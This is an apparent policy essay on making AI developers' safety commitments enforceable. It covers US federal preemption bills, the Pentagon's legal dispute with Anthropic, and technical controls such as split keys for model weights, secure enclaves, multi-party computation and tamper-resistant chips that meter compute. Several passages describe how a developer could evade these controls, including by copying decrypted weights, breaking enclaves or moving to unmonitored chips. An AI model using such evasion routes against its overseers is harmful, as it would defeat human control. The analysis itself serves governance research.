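Under these arrangements, a release goes ahead unless somebody objects, so the official or judge has to learn of a danger in time to act. This demands less of developers than having to get a licence before every release, but it protects the public less when a company hides a problem or an agency is slow.

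#### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose their own duties on developers, such as auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). States could still protect consumers and children.

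A single national rule would be simpler for developers to follow, but it would leave one federal department in charge of decisions that several states can now make independently. If the Secretary of Commerce didn't want to act, a state attorney general could do much less about it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its effect on state laws made it worse than nothing. Anthropic's draft drew the same complaint, and Cimino promised to rewrite it so that states kept a clearer role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

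#### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so California or New York could keep stricter rules. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

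Senators have been drafting their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would let the government block models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state laws.

On 30 November, Amodei asked for more than Anthropic's draft contained, including a power to block training runs and a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build better ones. Cimino had said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether some of Amodei's ideas about pacing could become legislation. Lau and colleagues' list of changes to the FRONTIER Act includes disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but no waiting period.

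### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All of these plans assume that the government wants developers to be more careful, but in 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop two of its restrictions.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

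The department had a serious argument. Commanders need to know that the software they rely on in an operation will work, and according to court records, Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. Elected officials are also supposed to decide how a democracy fights its wars, within limits that legislators set. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and the department could buy from a supplier that didn't have them.

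In February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The department began to remove Claude from its systems and also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but Amodei refused to give way.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling against the designation under that law in a California federal court on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful in August. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government,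 according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The other law is broader, because it covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology the government uses. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that lets the government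 blacklist a company.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the court delayed the effect of its ruling and that Anthropic was considering a further challenge. The decision didn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's ruling against the other designation still stood.

Under Katsas's reasoning, a developer that makes such a pledge more credible by enforcing it more firmly also strengthens the government's case for calling the developer a risk. If a limit exists only in a contract, the customer can ignore it and face a lawsuit later. A limit trained into the model is harder to ignore, but Katsas cited this kind of restriction as support for the department's decision.

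The dispute also shows how a state can change the developer's losses in the earlier example. Europe's fines increase the loss from breaking a promise, which was 4 in that example. The Pentagon's sanctions increased the loss from keeping one, which was 10. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic's public stance in February "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

### Which pledges a state will protect

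A state's veto makes a pledge more credible only if the state wants the developer to keep it. In June, the US government pressed Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards against hackers, a few months after punishing the company for its limits on surveillance and weapons. Both actions make sense for a government concerned mainly with national security. Such a government benefits when a company keeps dangerous skills away from criminals and foreign rivals, but it loses some freedom when the company limits what the government's own forces can do.

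A promise not to help people make biological weapons should therefore have dependable support from almost any government. A promise to pause is harder to judge. A government that fears an accident will want the developer to keep that promise, while one that fears losing a race with China may want the developer to continue development. The same officials may change their minds after an incident or an election. English creditors faced a similar change in political support when the Tories replaced the Whigs.

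Dividing power within government offers some protection. Lin could rule against the Defense Department because the department cannot dismiss a federal judge, and state attorneys general answer to their own voters. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, regardless of the White House's position. This is a good reason to keep state laws alongside a federal blocking power.

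A government veto helps less with a promise that restrains the government itself. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission would be poorly placed to enforce Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. Lin's ruling can protect the company from one unlawful punishment, but it cannot make the Pentagon buy a model that refuses some of its orders. For now, whether the limit holds depends on how much government business Anthropic is willing to lose.

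## Splitting control of weights and compute by technical means

A government that wants to stop a model has to notice the danger, issue an order and get the developer to obey it. Some engineers would rather build machines that cannot run a model or start training one until several parties approve. A developer would then have to disable or bypass the approval mechanism to break its safety commitment.

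### Dividing a key among several people

The standard method for splitting control of a secret comes from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper opens with eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead uses arithmetic to let any *k* of *n* people recover a secret number, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

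Suppose we want to split the secret number 5 among five people so that any three of them can recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes the formula f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². Each person receives the value of f(x) for a different x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

| Holder (x) | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder) |
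|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by calculating 3·10 − 3·2 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 cancel the formula's x and x² terms, leaving only the secret. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

Holders 1 and 2 cannot recover the secret without the third holder. They can calculate 3·10 − 3·2 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, so they know that the secret is 7 plus the third holder's share, again reduced to its remainder. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16. If it is 0, the secret is 7, and if it is 15, the sum is 22 and the secret is 5. A faster computer would not help them, because all 17 possible secrets fit what they know equally well.

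A developer could use this scheme to protect model weights by encrypting them with a short key and splitting the key. Splitting the weights themselves would require each of five holders to store a file the size of the model, because each share is as large as the secret. Real keys are usually one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers instead of 17, so nobody can guess them.

Splitting the key also removes much of the risk of theft. If each custodian faces the 3 percent annual risk used earlier, thieves would get at least one of five full copies in 14.1 percent of years, but three of five shares in only about 0.03 percent.

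Shamir's scheme allows some people to hold more shares than others. In his example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. Anyone assessing a developer's scheme should therefore check how many shares each party holds, as well as how many parties there are.

Shamir thought the method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but he warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group. The choice of *k* determines how serious this problem is. The following table assumes, as in the earlier model of veto holders, that each of five independent holders has a 40 percent chance of consenting to a breach. It also assumes that each has a 90 percent chance of being available and willing to approve a legitimate use.

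| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders consent to a breach | Chance that enough holders approve a legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 92.2% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 66.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 31.7% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0% | 59.0% |

With holders this lenient, a 3-of-5 rule is only slightly better than giving one holder a veto, which would allow a breach 40 percent of the time. If the developer keeps one of the five shares, it needs only two of the other four, and the chance of a breach rises to about 52 percent. Requiring four shares looks like the best compromise here, although the developer would have to wait for approval about one time in twelve.

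### Copying weights after decryption

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the holders lose their power once they release the key. To run a model, a computer has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips' memory, and whoever operates the computer may be able to copy them from there. The holders might think they have approved a week of safety tests, while the developer keeps the decrypted weights and uses the model to write code for the next one.

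Some newer methods let the holders decrypt a file together without assembling the whole key. This makes the key harder to steal, but the decrypted weights still end up on somebody's machine. To keep their veto, the holders need either a machine whose operator cannot read its memory or a way to run the model without putting the weights back together.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that keeps programs and data hidden from the computer's owner. The holders of a split key could use one as follows:

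1. The developer loads an agreed program into the enclave, such as one that runs the model with its misuse filters switched on.
2. The chip produces a statement identifying the program and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware.
3. Each holder checks the statement and sends a share that only this enclave can read.
4. The enclave combines the shares, decrypts the weights and answers users' requests without letting the weights out.

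The holders then consent to a particular program instead of handing the developer a file to use as it likes. If the developer removes the misuse filters, the statement changes and the holders can withhold their shares.

Enclaves can run a model with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank as the model handled longer inputs and more requests at once. On the newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1 to 3 percent in a well-configured system, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they compared the same work with and without protection on one machine.

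*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that, with protection on, the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so a developer might also need spare chips for busy periods. The B200 tests used one machine, so they are weak evidence about training a frontier model, which spreads the work over thousands of machines.

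A more serious doubt is whether an enclave can keep out the owner of the machine. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that Nvidia did not claim at the time that its protection could resist sophisticated physical tampering. They add that researchers sometimes find serious enclave flaws that attackers can exploit without opening the machine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-funded government.

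A developer with its own data centre can examine the hardware for as long as it wants and employs people who know the machines well. But breaking enclaves on a large scale would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. Petrie and Aarne think limited security may be enough for regulation within one country, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. An enclave could therefore make it risky, though not impossible, to secretly break a safety pledge.

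The key holders also have to trust the chip manufacturer. If its chips sign false statements, the holders may release their shares to a program they never approved. A manufacturer that sells the developer billions of dollars' worth of hardware has a conflict of interest in that role.

### Running a model on split data

Multi-party computation does not need a trusted chip. Several parties each hold a share of the data and calculate with it, without anyone seeing the whole. Some calculations are easy. To double the secret 5 from the earlier example without revealing it, each holder doubles her own share. The shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 become 3, 4 and 13, and the recovery formula gives 3·3 − 3·4 + 13 = 10.

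Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. If the holders multiply their shares of each, the results fit a formula with terms up to x⁴, so three shares are no longer enough to recover the answer. The holders have to exchange messages to turn the results back into shares that any three of them can use. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Other steps, such as comparing numbers, take still more messages.

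If running the model requires a party's share of the weights, that party can stop the model at any time by switching off its own server. The developer can't continue alone because it has no complete copy of the weights.

For large models, though, the method is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites an earlier result of about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. The same paper cites benchmarks in which enclaves added less than 7 percent to the time a model takes to answer.

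Newer systems are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system that runs on two servers, each with one graphics chip. It processed 128 tokens with BERT-large, a language model much smaller even than LLaMA-7B, in about a quarter less time than the previous leading system. But a speedup of that size would not make the method practical for a frontier model. Better networks wouldn't be enough either, because *Federated Inference* (2026) found that even small models ran much more slowly under multi-party computation when there was no network delay.

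The security proof in *FuseFSS* also assumes that both parties follow the agreed procedure, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A developer that wants to break its word may well not follow the procedure. And if the two parties secretly cooperate, they can put the weights back together.

For now, only enclaves are fast enough to run a large model. Multi-party computation could still do smaller jobs, such as handling the key that unlocks the enclave.

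### Chips that check their own use

Protecting the weights of one model does not stop a developer from training another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that would let AI chips enforce rules about their own use. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The proposal is intended mainly for agreements between governments, but a single developer could use the same device to back up a promise.

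Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. This processor could monitor the data going in and out and some of the chip's activity. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the device's secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

To enforce a limit on training, the guarantee processors would count the operations that went into a model. Each processor would pass on its results with a signed receipt for the count so far, and the next would add its own operations to that count. The developer could then prove that a model had used less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact amount or how it had trained the model.

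The receipts have to record which chip did which work, because otherwise the same work can be counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds its own 2,000 again, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

Receipts can also help show that a developer has not done something. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If receipts for permitted work account for 7.1 million, at most 100,000 are left, which is too few to hide a training run that needs 2 million. This works only for chips the people checking know about.

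The guarantee processor could enforce other rules, for example by blocking further training until the developer had run a particular safety test, or by encrypting a model's weights so that only approved devices could use them. The processor could keep restraining the developer after the holders had released the key, which a split key alone cannot do.

Some pledges would be difficult to turn into rules for a chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in software, where the chip can't detect whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A promise to train only "safe" models would be just as hard to check, because researchers have no precise definition of safety. A limit on the number of operations is much easier to check, but a developer might get round it by building a system from several smaller models that each stay below the limit.

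Protecting weights is also harder than enforcing limits on training. A developer would have to tamper with many devices to train a forbidden model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that someone may need to break into only one device to extract a finished model.

### Who can change the rules on a chip

The designers want the rules to be easy to update because AI changes quickly and early versions will contain mistakes. In their scheme, a device would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them. The rules could require a signature from the chip's owner alone, or from at least *k* of *n* governments. The device would check that each signature was genuine and came from a different party.

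If the owner can change the rules on its own, the device can still help prove what the owner has done, but it gives nobody else a veto. Under a 2-of-3 rule shared by a developer, a regulator and an evaluator, any two can overrule the third, so the regulator and evaluator could tighten a limit despite the developer's objection, but the developer and evaluator could also remove it despite the regulator's. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, so a developer that wanted people to believe its pledge could require two signatures to tighten a limit and all three to loosen it.

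An update can also change who must approve later updates. This is the power of amendment again, and it should require the strictest approval threshold. Otherwise two parties could remove the third with one innocent-looking update. The designers would like some rules to be permanent, but they doubt that early devices could support this, partly because nobody could fix a mistake in a permanent rule.

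Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar choice between giving every party a veto and letting a large majority decide. If every party has a veto, the one most willing to take risks can block any new restriction. If a large majority decides, it can write rules that harm one member. A developer might reasonably fear this if its rivals, or evaluators paid by those rivals, held the other votes.

### Commitments and permissions that expire

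Petrie and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", which a chip's owner makes voluntarily. The owner loads a rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, and cannot remove it for a fixed period. The device can prove to others that the rule is in force.

When Anthropic postponed pre-training until January 2027, it could have used such devices to lock its chips against large training runs until then and let anyone check the lock. Its cloud suppliers would have had to install the devices too.

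Committing for a fixed period limits the damage if the rule turns out to be a mistake. The developer can also give others warning by promising to renew its commitment early. For example, if it commits for 90 days and promises to renew after 60, a missed renewal gives regulators and rivals 30 days to respond. Two rivals that are each afraid to go first could take turns, committing a tenth of their chips at a time.

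A commitment of this kind restrains the developer until it expires, whereas an operating licence restrains the developer once it expires, because the chip works only while the licence is valid. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block any "stop" message before it reached the device, so the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that runs out. Parliament restrained William III in much the same way by granting his customs revenue for short periods.

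If a licence lasts three months, a developer can ignore a new rule for up to three months. A shorter licence gives the regulator more power but also makes its mistakes more harmful, because a late renewal could shut down a data centre that had broken no rule. To limit this danger, the device could still allow a basic set of uses, such as running small models, after a licence expires.

### What engineers had built by 2025

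Few of these parts existed for AI chips when Petrie and Aarne described the technology in April 2025.

| Part of the system | What existed by April 2025 | What remained a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how a chip is used | A prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use | A guarantee processor with direct access to the chip's data |
| Protection against tampering | Sealed enclosures for small security processors | Similar enclosures for powerful, hot-running AI chips |
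| Private testing of models | A prototype using existing enclaves | Tests that remain reliable if a developer tries to cheat |
| Enforcing rules | Signed software updates on ordinary devices | Rules for frontier training that several parties control |

Four security processors, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating in the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne weren't sure that even these would withstand attackers with a government's resources.

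They estimated that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. If it fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment might take two to four years. Building the device into new AI chips would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne thought those chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer began work. If work had begun in April 2025, that would be between about the start of 2029 and early 2033, so the built-in version may arrive too late for pledges about the next few generations of models.

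A simpler option would be to change the firmware, the basic software inside a chip, so that existing chips needed a regularly renewed licence from a regulator or the manufacturer. This might be possible much sooner, but it would probably need the manufacturer's help and would be easier to defeat.

### Moving to other chips

The main limit on devices that cover only some data centres, according to Aarne and Petrie, is that a developer willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to chips without the device. They therefore think that enforcing safety rules in a few data centres adds little beyond verifying what happens there.

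If a lock covers only some chips, a developer could break its commitment by moving to others. The easier those are to find, the weaker the commitment. Moving a large training run takes time and money, and a supplier might refuse to help, so even a partial lock could delay a breach and make it more visible. Locking the weights to approved devices as well would help more, because a developer that switched to other chips would have to abandon the model and train a replacement.

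Governments could close the gap by requiring the devices in all large AI data centres, tracking chip production and looking for hidden stockpiles. The developer would then have far fewer other places to get compute. But this would depend on law and inspectors as much as on the devices, and it would give whoever controlled the rules a great deal of power over everyone who needs AI chips.

### Choosing the key holders

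A technical lock can't make the people who hold its key shares refuse to open it. They still have to meet the conditions any veto depends on, including wanting to stop the breach when the decision comes. Five directors of the same company could hold one key share each and all approve a dangerous release because it would raise the company's stock price. If all five lived in one country, its government might be able to order them to hand over their key shares.

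Some developers already use a limited form of threshold control. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. This makes theft by a single employee harder, but it does not restrain the company if both people are its employees.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer needs an outsider's key to run or train a model. The powers that Anthropic and OpenAI say they have given their trust, foundation and evaluators are to make appointments, grant approvals and get information, and the companies could physically ignore them. Companies keep many security details private, so a developer could have given outsiders keys without announcing it. But a secret arrangement would do little to make its public pledges more credible.

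Copies made before the developer installed the lock are also a problem. Encrypting one file doesn't lock the backups, versions saved during training or a copy that a partner already holds, and deleting every copy the developer admits to doesn't prove that no others exist. A flexHEG could show that a model's weights had never left a particular group of devices, but only if the developer had trained the model on those devices from the start. A developer that wants outsiders to trust the lock should therefore install it before training begins.
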